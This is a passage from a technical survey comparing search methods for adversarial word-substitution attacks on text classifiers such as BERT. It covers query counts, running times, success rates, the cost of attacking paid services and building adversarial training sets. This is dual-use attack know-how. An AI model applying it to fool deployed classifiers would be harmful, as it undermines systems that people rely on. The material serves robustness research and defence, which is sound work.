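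A limit on changed words also reduces the running time of greedy and beam search, because each round adds one change. With at most five changes, the bound falls from 630 to 270 for greedy search and from 4,620 to 1,740 for beam search. The same limit doesn't reduce the number of generations in a population method.

The swarm's total is 72,000 if every particle mutates in every iteration. If 10% of the words in each particle have changed, about 80% of the particles mutate, and the expected total is about 57,600.

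Many of the texts are also repeats. The genetic algorithm runs up to 180 tests to build its first population, but the 20-word text has only 60 variants with a single change, so if it runs all 180, at least 120 are repeats. Beam search also produces repeats, because it can reach the same text by making two changes in either order. If the eight texts in the beam have each changed a different word, 28 of the 456 candidates in the second round are repeats.

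TextAttack stores the victim model's outputs and the results of constraint checks so that it doesn't have to process the same text twice. Morris and colleagues found that this alone made the genetic algorithm five times faster, so about 80% of its running time had gone on repeated work. Looking up a stored result isn't a query as defined here, because the attack sends nothing to the victim model. But a program that counts every request for a score would include these lookups, so two published average query counts may not measure quite the same thing.

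The genetic algorithm can also take far more queries than the 3,600 its formula gives. In TextAttack's version, each child of a crossover takes one query before it mutates. These queries and those for the first population bring a full run to 4,900. If no substitute for the drawn word improves the score, the code draws another word, and it may go through every word that has substitutes. In the worst case, each mutation tests all 60 changes, as in the swarm, and the total approaches 75,600.

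This probably helps explain why, in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, the genetic algorithm averaged about seven to ten times as many queries against BERT on the longer Yelp reviews as on one-sentence film reviews. The formula doesn't predict that difference.

### Time that the query count leaves out

Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries as a stand-in for running time. The number of queries matters in itself to an attacker who is querying someone else's service, which may charge for each query or block an account that sends too many. A researcher with a copy of the model is more likely to care about running time, and an attack can run for many seconds without querying the model.

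Constraint checks are the main example of work that the query count leaves out. According to TextAttack's *Attack API Reference*, the attack filters candidate texts through the constraints and sends only those that pass to the victim model. Suppose a word has 50 neighbours in the embedding space and a sentence encoder rejects 45 of the resulting texts. The attack makes five queries, but the encoder, also a neural network, has to process all 50 texts. A stricter threshold would lower the query count without saving any encoder time on those candidates.

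Population methods need additional checks because a mixture of two acceptable texts isn't always acceptable. When a crossover breaks a constraint, TextAttack mixes the same parents again, up to 20 more times, and then falls back on one of the parents. The 1,180 crossovers in a full run could involve up to 24,780 attempts, each with constraint checks. A crossover that fails every time takes the longest but adds nothing to the query count. The swarm's moves have the same retry limit.

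Published timings rarely separate queries from the rest of the work, but those of Singh and colleagues allow a rough estimate. BAE, which runs BERT to find substitutes, took 666 seconds against a small convolutional network and 1,484 seconds against BERT. If querying the small network took almost no time, and BAE tried about as many candidates in both cases, then finding and checking substitutes took about 45% of the time in the attack on BERT. The same calculation for GAversary, which finds substitutes much faster, gives 66 seconds out of 1,547, or 4%. Both shares may be too low, since BERT was harder to fool and the attacks probably tried more candidates against it.

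The number of queries therefore predicts running time well for an attack like GAversary on a large victim model, but poorly when the victim is small or the attack uses large models of its own.

### Batches and waiting

A graphics card can often classify a batch of short texts in little more time than it takes to classify one, and TextAttack uses batches of up to 32 by default. Attacks differ in how fully they fill these batches.

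A deletion ranking can test all 20 deletions at once, but it then has to test substitutes one word at a time. Each word has only three substitutes, so its 80 queries take 21 batches. Greedy search tests many positions together, so it can fit its 630 queries into 30 batches. It needs about eight times as many queries as the ranking but only 1.4 times as many batches, so on a fast card with short texts, the difference in running time may be much smaller than the difference in queries.

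Population-based attacks should suit batching even better. The attack can test all the children of a generation together, but the generations must run in sequence because each draws its parents from the one before. If the genetic algorithm skipped the separate test of each crossover, its full run of 1,240 mutations would fit into 126 batches.

TextAttack's genetic algorithm mutates one child at a time and sends that child's three substitutes to the model in a separate call, which makes 1,240 small calls for the mutations and another 1,180 for the crossovers. The swarm makes a separate call for each position of each particle, so its 72,000 queries take 24,000 calls, when full batches would take 2,260. Some of the slowness of these two methods in TextAttack therefore comes from how the code is written, and larger batches could remove it without changing the search.

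Attacks on different texts are independent of each other, so a researcher can split a dataset across several graphics cards. TextAttack has an option for this. Splitting the dataset shortens the wait, but the total computation stays the same.

### The cost of failed attacks

Alzantot and colleagues' figure of 43.5 seconds per review is an average over successful attacks only, and the average query counts in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark also exclude failures. But failed attacks usually take more time and queries. A genetic algorithm may stop after a few generations if it succeeds, but it normally runs all 20 if it fails. TextAttack has a setting that ends the search early when no candidate improves the score, but it is off by default, and the default query budget is unlimited.

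If a share s of the attacks succeed, using Q_s queries on average, and each failure uses Q_f, the average cost per attempted text is

s·Q_s + (1 − s)·Q_f.

Dividing this by s gives the number of queries per adversarial text. Suppose that on the 20-word texts, the genetic algorithm takes 1,000 queries when it succeeds and the full 3,600 when it fails, and the ranking takes 40 when it succeeds and the full 80 when it fails.

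| Method and success rate | Average over successes | Per attempted text | Per adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, 60% | 1,000 | 2,040 | 3,400 |
| Genetic algorithm, 20% | 1,000 | 3,080 | 15,400 |
| Ranking, 60% | 40 | 56 | 93 |
| Ranking, 20% | 40 | 72 | 360 |

The average number of queries over successes is the same at both success rates, even though the genetic algorithm needs more than four times as many queries per adversarial text at the lower rate. Failures also raise the number of queries that ranking needs per adversarial text, but each failure wastes at most 80.

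A success rate of 20% isn't unusual under strict constraints. With substitutes from word embeddings, the genetic algorithm in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark fooled BERT on 21.8% of one-sentence reviews. Its average of 516 queries covers only the successful attacks, so it excludes more than three quarters of the attempts. Some of the failed attempts may have needed few queries, because there is little to test when a text's words have few permitted substitutes.

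Averaging query counts over only the successful attacks can also make a better method look worse. Suppose one attack succeeds on 50 easy texts with 100 queries each. A second attack does the same on those texts and also succeeds on 20 harder ones with 1,000 queries each. The second attack's average is 357 queries, more than three times the first's.

Published running times are consistent with failed attacks taking longer than successful ones. *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reported that earlier heuristic attacks, including the particle swarm of Zang and colleagues, took an average of 58.5 seconds per text on IMDB and 177.8 seconds on AG's News. The news items took longer even though they are much shorter than the film reviews, most likely because they are harder to attack and more of the runs continue to the last iteration. In Morris and colleagues' tests against BERT, the faster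 genetic algorithm succeeded on 46.7% of IMDB reviews but only 18.1% of news items, and the particle swarm succeeded on 100% and 79.4%, respectively.

A query budget limits how many queries a failed attack can use. If the genetic algorithm in the example stopped at 1,800 queries, each failure would use half as many, but attacks that needed more than 1,800 to succeed would now fail.

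## Comparisons with the same candidates and query budgets

New attacks often change both the search algorithm and the rules on which altered texts it may use. If the new rules permit more texts, the success rate can rise even if the algorithm is no better. Yoo and colleagues give TextFooler as an example. Jin and colleagues compared it with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, but TextFooler filtered its candidates with a sentence encoder, while the genetic algorithm used a language model.

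Ready-made attacks in software libraries have the same problem. The genetic attack in TextAttack has its own limits on changed words and embedding distance, and doesn't recheck its constraints after crossover. Running it against another ready-made attack therefore compares their settings as well as their search methods.

To show that a new search is better, a researcher has to run it with the old attack's substitutes and constraints. Ren and colleagues did this for PWWS, and Zang and colleagues did it for particle swarm optimization in a crossed experiment, but each group tested only a few algorithms.

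### The benchmark of Yoo and colleagues

Yoo and colleagues ran every algorithm in each of three search spaces:

- neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings, with a word similarity and a BERTScore of at least 0.9;
- HowNet substitutes, with a BERTScore of at least 0.9;
- WordNet synonyms, with a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9.

BERTScore measures how closely the words of two texts match, using BERT's representation of each word in context. In all three spaces, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the attack could change each word only once and could not change stop words. Crossovers also had to meet the constraints.

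The victim models were BERT and an LSTM. The researchers attacked both models on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 one-sentence MR film reviews, but only BERT on 1,000 SNLI sentence pairs. The genetic algorithm and the swarm each used a population of 60 texts and ran for up to 20 rounds. No attack had a query limit. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Victim, dataset, substitutes | Random order | Masking ranking | PWWS | Greedy | Beam of 8 | Genetic | Swarm |
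|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp, embeddings | 29.9%, 61 | 33.2%, 187 | 35.3%, 259 | 39.5%, 810 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 37.6%, 5,098 | 47.2%, 20,279 |
| BERT, Yelp, HowNet | 72.3%, 279 | 92.3%, 344 | 95.1%, 1,300 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 96.6%, 62,346 |
| BERT, Yelp, WordNet | 53.9%, 118 | 55.3%, 232 | 58.2%, 395 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 74.9%, 28,971 |
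| BERT, MR, embeddings | 17.6%, 12 | 17.8%, 28 | 21.0%, 41 | 20.6%, 35 | 21.8%, 175 | 21.8%, 516 | 21.8%, 2,413 |
| BERT, MR, HowNet | 48.8%, 49 | 53.6%, 58 | 73.6%, 205 | 78.6%, 214 | 81.2%, 632 | 80.0%, 1,670 | 82.4%, 2,039 |
| BERT, MR, WordNet | 53.4%, 24 | 55.6%, 40 | 58.2%, 71 | 59.4%, 69 | 65.8%, 303 | 65.6%, 1,063 | 65.4%, 2,078 |
| BERT, SNLI, embeddings | 18.3%, 5 | 19.3%, 22 | 19.8%, 26 | 19.8%, 7 | 20.1%, 18 | 20.0%, 78 | 20.1%, 1,248 |
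| BERT, SNLI, HowNet | 82.6%, 30 | 85.1%, 47 | 86.9%, 116 | 87.3%, 77 | 89.4%, 125 | 89.0%, 477 | 89.1%, 398 |
| BERT, SNLI, WordNet | 46.2%, 11 | 47.3%, 30 | 49.1%, 42 | 49.6%, 19 | 52.6%, 49 | 52.2%, 250 | 51.9%, 975 |
| LSTM, Yelp, embeddings | 47.4%, 57 | 49.3%, 133 | 51.2%, 247 | 53.0%, 682 | 53.5%, 4,516 | 51.3%, 5,212 | 54.9%, 17,647 |
| LSTM, Yelp, HowNet | 88.3%, 217 | 95.2%, 222 | 97.3%, 1,212 | 98.2%, 2,611 | 98.6%, 13,643 | 98.3%, 7,408 | 98.8%, 34,659 |
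| LSTM, Yelp, WordNet | 74.6%, 98 | 75.8%, 204 | 77.8%, 361 | 80.0%, 982 | 82.3%, 6,240 | 78.5%, 7,245 | 84.4%, 17,145 |
| LSTM, MR, embeddings | 34.4%, 11 | 35.8%, 27 | 37.6%, 40 | 38.4%, 29 | 38.6%, 127 | 39.0%, 375 | 39.0%, 1,592 |
| LSTM, MR, HowNet | 68.0%, 40 | 81.0%, 51 | 86.2%, 203 | 87.6%, 187 | 88.8%, 427 | 88.6%, 949 | 89.0%, 795 |
| LSTM, MR, WordNet | 71.8%, 22 | 72.0%, 36 | 73.4%, 68 | 74.2%, 59 | 76.0%, 222 | 76.0%, 730 | 76.6%, 1,179 |

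The search space usually affected the success rate more than the algorithm did. For BERT on Yelp, replacing the masking-based ranking with the swarm raised the success rate by 14 points when both used embeddings, while keeping the ranking and switching from embeddings to HowNet raised it by 59. Comparing the ranking with HowNet substitutes (92.3%) to the swarm with embeddings (47.2%) would therefore make the ranking seem like a far better algorithm.

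Some of the extra successes with HowNet probably came from texts whose meaning had changed. Yoo and colleagues didn't check the similarity of individual HowNet words because they assumed that a curated source supplies words of similar meaning, but HowNet also offers "ham" as a substitute for "pie".

### What the extra queries buy

Either the swarm or the beam of eight had the highest success rate in every row, sometimes in a tie. On average, the swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as the beam and succeeded 1.2 percentage points more often. That average leaves out one outlier, SNLI with embeddings, where the swarm used 69 times as many.

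Nearly all of the swarm's advantage comes from the long Yelp reviews. Over the six Yelp rows, its success rate was on average 2.8 percentage points higher than the beam's, and it used about 2.5 to 4 times as many queries. Over the nine rows with short texts, the average difference was 0.1 points. A single text accounts for 0.2 points on MR, so the two methods were effectively equal on short texts, where the swarm nearly always used at least three times as many queries.

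The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 rows and succeeded more often in only one, by 0.4 points.

PWWS had little advantage over plain greedy search. It used more queries in eight rows, all with short texts, and succeeded more often in two. Greedy search's success rate was about 1.5 points higher on average. On Yelp, though, PWWS used 27% to 46% as many queries as greedy search, so it may still suit long texts.

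On Yelp, the masking-based ranking came within 8 points of greedy search with less than a quarter of the queries. For BERT on MR with HowNet, it fell 25 points behind, but greedy search still needed only 214 queries on these short texts, compared with 58 for the ranking. Ranking the words by gradients, which requires access to the model's internals, took fewer queries than masking in every row, but masking and deletion succeeded at least as often in 12 of the 15 rows.

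Yoo and colleagues recommend greedy search with word importance ranking for long texts or when time is limited, and beam search or particle swarm optimization otherwise. For short texts, their results support beam search over particle swarm optimization.

### Success at each query budget

An unlimited run shows the highest success rate each method can reach, but an attacker limited to 500 queries needs to know the rate at that budget. Yoo and colleagues therefore plotted success rates against the query budget, up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI.

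On Yelp and MR, the ranking methods' success rates rose fastest and then levelled off. Greedy and beam search overtook them as the query budget grew, while the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization lagged behind. On SNLI, where the texts are short and have few substitutes, ranking the words used too large a share of the queries to be worthwhile.

The swarm starts slowly because each particle that mutates scores every permitted substitute. For a 136-word Yelp review with about 0.7 permitted substitutes per word, that would take about 95 queries per particle. If most of the 60 particles mutate, one round would take over 5,000 queries, so a budget of 1,000 would run out partway through the first round. The masking-based ranking would need about 230 queries to test every word and every substitute.

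With very small query budgets, replacing words in random order worked better than first ranking them by masking, because the replacements could start immediately. Masking did better as soon as the budget was large enough to finish the ranking.

The best algorithm also depends on the budget in other kinds of search. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested evolutionary searches in which a language model proposes programs. On one task, the strategy that ranked last with a single run ranked first with forty runs.

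### How much of the text each method changes

Yoo and colleagues also measured how many words each method changed, using only texts that every method had attacked successfully. Otherwise, a method could look worse because it also succeeded on harder texts. The table gives the share of words changed in the attacks on BERT.

| Method | Yelp, embeddings | Yelp, WordNet | MR, embeddings | MR, WordNet |
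|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 8 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| Greedy | 3.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 10.3% |
| PWWS | 4.4% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| Genetic | 5.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 12.3% |
| Masking ranking | 6.5% | 9.0% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Swarm | 6.6% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| Random order | 8.2% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 17.3% |

On Yelp, swarm search changed about twice as many words as beam search, and slightly more than the masking-based ranking. Its texts were also less fluent. When candidate words came from embeddings, perplexity rose by 47% for swarm search and 20% for beam search. Swarm search stops at its first success without checking whether all of its changes were needed, whereas greedy and beam search make one change at a time and always choose among the most damaging.

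The swarm's higher success rate on long reviews therefore comes with lower text quality as well as more queries. If the attacker needs close paraphrases, a beam may produce more usable texts even with a lower success rate.

### The challenge from random substitution

Berger and colleagues asked whether these benchmarks need a search algorithm. They compared their attack, which estimates gradients from queries, with the benchmark's algorithms and with simple heuristics that pick a neighbouring word without using the model's scores.

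Under the strict constraints, the optimization-based attack was no better than the existing methods. Repeated random substitution performed nearly as well as the search algorithms with about a tenth of the queries. When the researchers removed the constraints, simple heuristics succeeded on nearly every text, and gradient estimates helped only slightly. They concluded that the constraints were too strict and the tasks too easy for meaningful research on search.

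The strict constraints left an average of 0.72 substitutes per word. A 20-word text then has about 14 possible single-word changes and at most 1.72^20, or roughly 51,000, altered versions, which an attacker could try in under a minute at a thousand queries per second. With three substitutes per word, the text would have about 1.1 trillion versions.

Random choice is at little disadvantage in such a small search space. If exactly one of the 14 single changes fools the model, greedy search still scores all 14 in its first round, while trying them in random order without repeats finds it after 7.5 queries on average. Many of the benchmark's successes needed only a single change, since beam search changed only 7.2% of the words in the MR reviews it attacked with embeddings, or between one and two words in a typical review.

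In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization also seemed to run out of adversarial texts to find. For BERT on MR with embeddings, each succeeded on exactly 109 of the 500 reviews. Three such different methods would be unlikely to reach the same number unless they had found nearly everything the constraints allowed, so a better search algorithm probably would not have succeeded on the remaining reviews.

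The algorithm matters much more in other rows of the same table. For BERT on MR with HowNet, beam search succeeded on 81.2% of the texts, while random order, which still picks the best substitute for each word, succeeded on only 48.8%. Berger and colleagues also found that loosening the similarity thresholds widened the gap between random substitution and search.

Their challenge is therefore mainly a criticism of the tests. An algorithm can't show an advantage if almost no changes are possible, or if almost any change works. The test needs a search space that permits many texts, few of which succeed, and the strict embedding space is a poor choice for this. The random baseline is still worth including in any comparison, because it shows how much of a success rate comes from the search space alone.

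### Two query counts for one genetic algorithm

Berger and colleagues report far more queries than Yoo and colleagues for the same genetic algorithm: 2,658.6 against 516 on MR, and 1,328.5 against 78 on SNLI. Their counts nearly match for greedy search, beam search and particle swarm optimization, so the two studies probably counted queries in the same way. They also share code, since Berger and colleagues' software, StatNLP's *DiscreteZoo*, is a copy of TextAttack and Yoo and colleagues' benchmark with new attacks added.

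A likely cause is the TextAttack setting that ends a genetic search when a generation brings no improvement. If Yoo and colleagues turned it on and Berger and colleagues left it off, failed attacks would have stopped early in the first study and run all 20 generations in the second. Neither paper confirms this, but it fits the size of the gap, since a full run makes 1,180 crossovers at one query each and the SNLI query counts differ by about 1,250.

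The explanation holds only if the averages include failed attacks, because the setting makes little difference to runs that succeed quickly. Yoo and colleagues label their counts as averages over successful attacks, but the swarm's counts seem inconsistent with that label. On SNLI, the swarm averaged 1,248 queries with embeddings and only 398 with HowNet, although HowNet gives it far more substitutes to test. Averages over all attempts would produce this pattern, because four in five attacks with embeddings fail, and each failed run scores 60 particles in each of 20 rounds, which takes 1,200 queries before any mutations.

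If so, the label is wrong, and part of the swarm's apparent query use comes from failed attacks. That would also explain the 69-fold outlier, because in a tiny search space a beam soon runs out of permitted changes and stops, while the swarm continues through its remaining rounds. The figures would still reflect the queries needed to attack a whole dataset, but they would be a less useful measure of how quickly the swarm succeeds when it can.

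### PARSE, and running times in seconds

In *PARSE*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tried to get most of greedy search's success with a number of queries closer to that of a ranking method. They noticed that saliency rankings are fragile. When they deleted the least important word of a text and ranked the rest again, an average of 45.5% of the words in MR reviews and 72.4% in Yelp reviews changed rank, though most words moved only a few places.

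PARSE ranks the words twice, before and after deleting the least important one. It gives each word that keeps its rank its own group, and puts words that change rank in a group with their neighbours in the ranking. It then takes the groups in order of importance, replaces all the words in each group together, and keeps the best w texts in a beam. In "This is a wonderful movie full of grace and hope", PARSE first replaces "wonderful" alone, then tests pairs of substitutes for "grace" and "hope". It can therefore find two changes that work only together, provided both words are in the same group.

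As described, PARSE tests every combination of substitutes in an unstable group, which would take far too many queries for long texts. Unstable groups in Yelp reviews average about ten words, and if each word can stay unchanged or take one of three substitutes, ten words have over a million combinations. PARSE averaged fewer than 2,000 queries on Yelp, so the program must test only a small part of these combinations.

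Zhan and colleagues ran every method on 500 texts per dataset, using the same graphics card. Substitute words came from HowNet or from ordinary GloVe vectors, and the new text had to be at least 90% similar to the original, as measured with BERT. The table shows success rates, average queries and seconds per text for attacks on an LSTM.

| Method | Yelp, GloVe | Yelp, HowNet | MR, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
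| Masking ranking | 94.8%, 268, 3.6 s | 94.9%, 221, 1.9 s | 72.5%, 52, 0.5 s |
| PARSE, w = 1 | 96.5%, 480, 5.9 s | 95.8%, 390, 3.1 s | 74.2%, 73, 0.6 s |
| PARSE, w = 8 | 98.6%, 1,839, 15 s | 98.4%, 1,189, 8.3 s | 80.4%, 159, 1.4 s |
| Greedy | 98.9%, 5,786, 172 s | 98.3%, 2,953, 56 s | 81.7%, 253, 2.9 s |
| Beam of 8 | 99.5%, 25,311, 917 s | 99.0%, 11,979, 201 s | 83.7%, 566, 11 s |
| Genetic | 99.3%, 10,197, 286 s | 98.7%, 7,991, 195 s | 88.4%, 2,579, 22 s |
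| Swarm | unfinished | 99.2%, 38,749, 634 s | 85.3%, 2,458, 13 s |

With GloVe substitutes, particle swarm search completed 224 of the 500 Yelp reviews in a week, or one every 45 minutes. Against a convolutional network, it completed 168, and beam search with a width of eight also failed to finish.

PARSE with a beam of eight had a success rate within 1.4 points of greedy search's in all eight combinations of victim, dataset and substitutes. On Yelp, it used 60% to 74% fewer queries and took 79% to 91% less time than greedy search. The beam contributes more to PARSE's success rate than the grouping does. On MR with HowNet, widening the beam from one to eight without grouping raised the success rate from 72.5% to 77.2%, and adding the grouping raised it to 80.4%.

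Running times differed between methods even more than query counts did. On Yelp with HowNet, greedy search made 13 times as many queries as the ranking but took 29 times as long. Larger batches should have narrowed the gap in time, so the extra time probably came from work other than querying the victim, such as the similarity check on each candidate. That check used BERT, a much larger network than the small LSTM under attack.

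A separate test by Zhan and colleagues shows how much the source of substitutes can affect running time. They attacked DistilBERT on 500 MR reviews, using a deletion ranking each time. With the substitutes and constraints of the TextBugger attack, the run averaged 51 queries per text and took 107 seconds in total. With those of BAE, which runs BERT to suggest words, it averaged 58 queries and took 830 seconds.

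Two features of the main experiment limit what can be concluded from it. Ordinary GloVe vectors put opposites close together, as the neighbours of "expensive" showed, so some of the near-perfect success rates may come from substitutions that reverse the meaning. The genetic algorithm also did surprisingly well on MR, beating the beam of eight by 2 to 7 points in all four combinations, whereas it beat the beam in only one of 15 rows in the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues. If Zhan and colleagues used a version that skips the constraint check after crossover, as TextAttack's ready-made attack does, the genetic algorithm had a larger search space than the other methods.

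BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters, is the largest victim model in these comparisons. The tests of Hybrid Select used larger models, including Llama 3, but they compared ways of ranking words, so they don't show how beam search or particle swarm optimization would perform against those models.

### Beam search and Metropolis-Hastings under one objective

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *SHARP*, compared beam search with Markov chain sampling, using the same objective and permitted edits for both. They attacked a part-of-speech tagger and a dependency parser rather than classifiers. A dependency parser links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on.

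Small edits often change the correct analysis of a sentence, so the attack can't assume that the original answer still holds. It uses two other parsers, A and B, as references. If V is the victim and sim is the share of words on which two parsers agree, the error score is

r = sim(A, B) + [1 − sim(V, A)] + [1 − sim(V, B)].

The score r is high when the two references agree with each other and the victim disagrees with both. The full objective multiplies r by the text's similarity to the original and divides the product by perplexity.

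At each step, the attack randomly picks a type of edit (replacement, insertion or deletion) and the word where it will make the edit. A masked language model supplies any new words. The beam search tests five candidates for each of its two current texts and keeps the best two. Unlike an ordinary beam search, it counts as sampling-based here because it picks positions at random. Metropolis-Hastings proposes one new text and accepts or rejects it using the standard Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule.

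The hybrid mostly uses Metropolis-Hastings steps at first and gradually switches to beam search. At step i of n, it chooses a beam step with probability i/(ρn), capped at 1, where ρ sets the length of the mixed phase. With 50 steps and ρ = 0.5, the probability is 20% at step 5 and reaches 100% at step 25.

The table gives the share of words that the victim got wrong, among those on which both references agreed, for 300 sentences.

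| Search | Parsing | Tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| Beam search | 31.7% | 12.8% |
| Hybrid | 32.8% | 13.1% |

Beam search did three to four times as well as Metropolis-Hastings, but the comparison matched the number of steps, not the number of texts scored. In 50 steps, beam search can score about 500 texts, while Metropolis-Hastings scores about 50.

Like that of Fraud's Bargain Attack, the objective also does little to keep the chain at a good text. If the references agree on 95% of the words, an edit that lowers the victim's agreement with each of them from 95% to 70% raises the error score only from 1.05 to 1.55, so the chain would often accept a proposal to undo it. A target distribution that rose more steeply with the error score might have produced a much better result.

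The hybrid beat beam search by 1.1 points on parsing and 0.3 on tagging. With 300 sentences, differences that small could be due to chance, so the experiment gives little support for adding random acceptance to beam search that already chooses positions at random.

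## Building large sets of adversarial text

One adversarial text is enough to show that a classifier has a weakness, but defending the classifier usually takes thousands. In adversarial training, a developer adds adversarial texts to the training data with their correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the changes. A developer can also train a second classifier, called a detector, to flag altered texts, using examples of the attacks it should recognise. Researchers also publish adversarial texts as benchmarks, so that others can test defences on the same texts without running the attacks again.

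### From one text to a whole dataset

The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues takes an average of 43.5 seconds per IMDB review, so attacking all 25,000 reviews in the training set would take 12.6 days. It takes 5 seconds per SNLI pair, so attacking the 550,152 training pairs would take about 32 days. Both estimates assume one graphics card from 2018, one attack per text, and the same average time across the whole dataset.

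That average is probably too low, since it leaves out failed attacks and, for IMDB, comes from shortened reviews. If a failed attack takes three times as long as a successful one, the IMDB total rises only to 13.3 days, because 97% of the attacks succeed. The SNLI total rises from 32 days to 51, because only 70% succeed. But this attack only turns entailment into contradiction or the reverse, so it would skip about a third of SNLI pairs, which are labelled neutral.

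Timings from a single machine give a fairer comparison between methods. At the speeds that Li, Shi and colleagues reported, 25,000 IMDB reviews would take 15.7 days with simulated annealing, 5.3 with PWWS and 2.7 with TextFooler. The gap was much wider in the tests by Zhan and colleagues. The particle swarm with GloVe substitutes took 45 minutes per Yelp review, so 25,000 reviews would take just over two years. The masking-based ranking took 3.6 seconds per review and would finish the same number in 25 hours.

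The next table scales up the average query counts from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark for attacks on BERT that used Yelp reviews and took substitute words from word embeddings. We assume that these averages hold for every attempt, including failed ones.

| Search | Queries for 25,000 reviews | Adversarial texts found | Queries per adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking ranking | 4.7 million | 8,300 | 563 |
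| Greedy | 20 million | 9,875 | 2,051 |
| Beam of 8 | 139 million | 10,675 | 12,988 |
| Genetic | 127 million | 9,400 | 13,559 |
| Swarm | 507 million | 11,800 | 42,964 |

The swarm finds 3,500 more adversarial texts than the ranking, but it uses about 143,500 queries for each extra one. Given about 35,500 reviews to attack, the ranking could match the swarm's total of 11,800 adversarial texts with about 6.6 million queries, far fewer than the swarm uses.

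A thorough search is therefore hard to justify when source texts are plentiful. It makes more sense when they are scarce, or when the developer wants adversarial examples from texts for which ranking fails to find any. A set built by ranking alone will mostly contain texts on which the model was easy to fool.

### How much newer hardware helps

The genetic algorithm took 12.6 days on IMDB with a 2018 card. A card ten times as fast would take 30 hours, and eight such cards could finish in under four. Even on the 2018 card, the 302-hour run would cost only $302 if a card rents for a dollar an hour. Genetic search is now quite affordable for short reviews and a small victim model.

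Faster hardware doesn't change the ratio between methods, though. The swarm search still needs 108 times as many queries as the ranking method. Victim models have also grown, and one with 8 billion parameters does roughly 70 times as much arithmetic per word as BERT-base, which more than cancels out the gain from a tenfold faster card.

If the victim model is a paid service, the attacker's hardware hardly matters. At a hundredth of a cent per query, the ranking method in the table would cost about $470 and the swarm method about $50,700.

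### The cost of a usable example

An altered text is only useful for training if its true label has survived. Let c be the average cost of an attempt, s the attack success rate, and v the share of successful attacks that leave the true label unchanged. The cost of one usable example is then

c / (s × v).

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy give the best comparison of v across attacks. They ran nine attacks from TextAttack, with default settings, against DistilBERT models trained on film and business reviews. They selected about 3,200 texts of at most 50 words from the 25,283 successes, and 378 people judged them. Participants chose the original label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

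| Attack | Family | Main source of substitutes | Original label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov | Greedy | Embeddings | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | Greedy | Embeddings | 85.9% |
| PWWS | Greedy | WordNet | 74.8% |
| Improved genetic algorithm | Evolutionary | Embeddings | 87.5% |
| Faster genetic algorithm | Evolutionary | Embeddings | 84.2% |
| Particle swarm | Evolutionary | HowNet | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | BERT | 71.1% |
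| BAE | Masked language model | BERT | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | Masked language model | 55.4% |

The simple averages are 82.5% for the greedy family, 78.4% for the evolutionary family and 60.6% for attacks that use masked language models. The source of the substitutes explains the results better than the search method does. All four attacks that use embeddings scored between 84% and 88%, not significantly below the unaltered texts, although two are greedy and two are evolutionary. The swarm attack's low score is probably due more to its substitutes, which come from HowNet, than to its search method.

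Combining these percentages with the benchmark's results for BERT on one-sentence film reviews gives a rough estimate of the computation needed per usable example. Each row pairs a search method with the substitutes that its published attack normally uses.

| Search and substitutes | Queries per attempt | Success rate | Label survives | Queries per usable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking ranking, embeddings | 28 | 17.8% | 85.9% | 183 |
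| PWWS, WordNet | 71 | 58.2% | 74.8% | 163 |
| Genetic, embeddings | 516 | 21.8% | 84.2% | 2,811 |
| Swarm, HowNet | 2,039 | 82.4% | 63.5% | 3,897 |

The benchmark's constraints were stricter than the default settings in the human study, so more labels would probably survive than the table assumes. That would hardly affect the comparison, because the queries per attempt differ by a factor of 73, while the survival rates in the table differ by a factor of 1.4 at most and the success rates by a factor of less than five. PWWS needs slightly fewer queries per usable example than the masking-based ranking, even though each attempt takes more than twice as many, because it succeeds much more often.

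Survival rates also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) paid Mechanical Turk workers to rate 5,581 altered texts, with five workers rating each. By their measure, 43% of TextFooler's successes on SST-2 and 41% on IMDB kept their label, about half the rate Dyrmishi and colleagues found.

One reason may be the rating scale. Asthana and colleagues had workers rate each text from 1 to 5, and counted the label as lost if the median for a positive or negative review was exactly 3. Participants in the other study had to choose between positive and negative, so some of them would have guessed right on an unclear text. Asthana and colleagues do not report how often unaltered reviews lost their label under the same test, which would show how strict it was.

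The kind of text also made a large difference. About half the altered texts kept their label on the three sentiment datasets, compared with 81% on the three datasets of abusive comments. Replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" reverses a judgment of an actor's performance, but changing one word in a hostile comment usually leaves it hostile.

### What adversarial training needs

Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the IMDB training set and trained a new model from scratch. It classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly, but it was no harder to fool on the test set. They attribute this to the variety of changes their attack can make. The added reviews also amounted to only 4% of the original training data, and all of them targeted the old model.

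Zang and colleagues added 692 examples from their swarm search to the SST-2 training set, about a tenth of its size, and saw small gains in robustness. The gains were larger when people had checked the examples by hand, which suggests that mislabeled examples had limited the improvement.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T, which Singh and colleagues later compared with GAversary, as an attack for adversarial training. It resembles TextFooler, with two main changes to save time:

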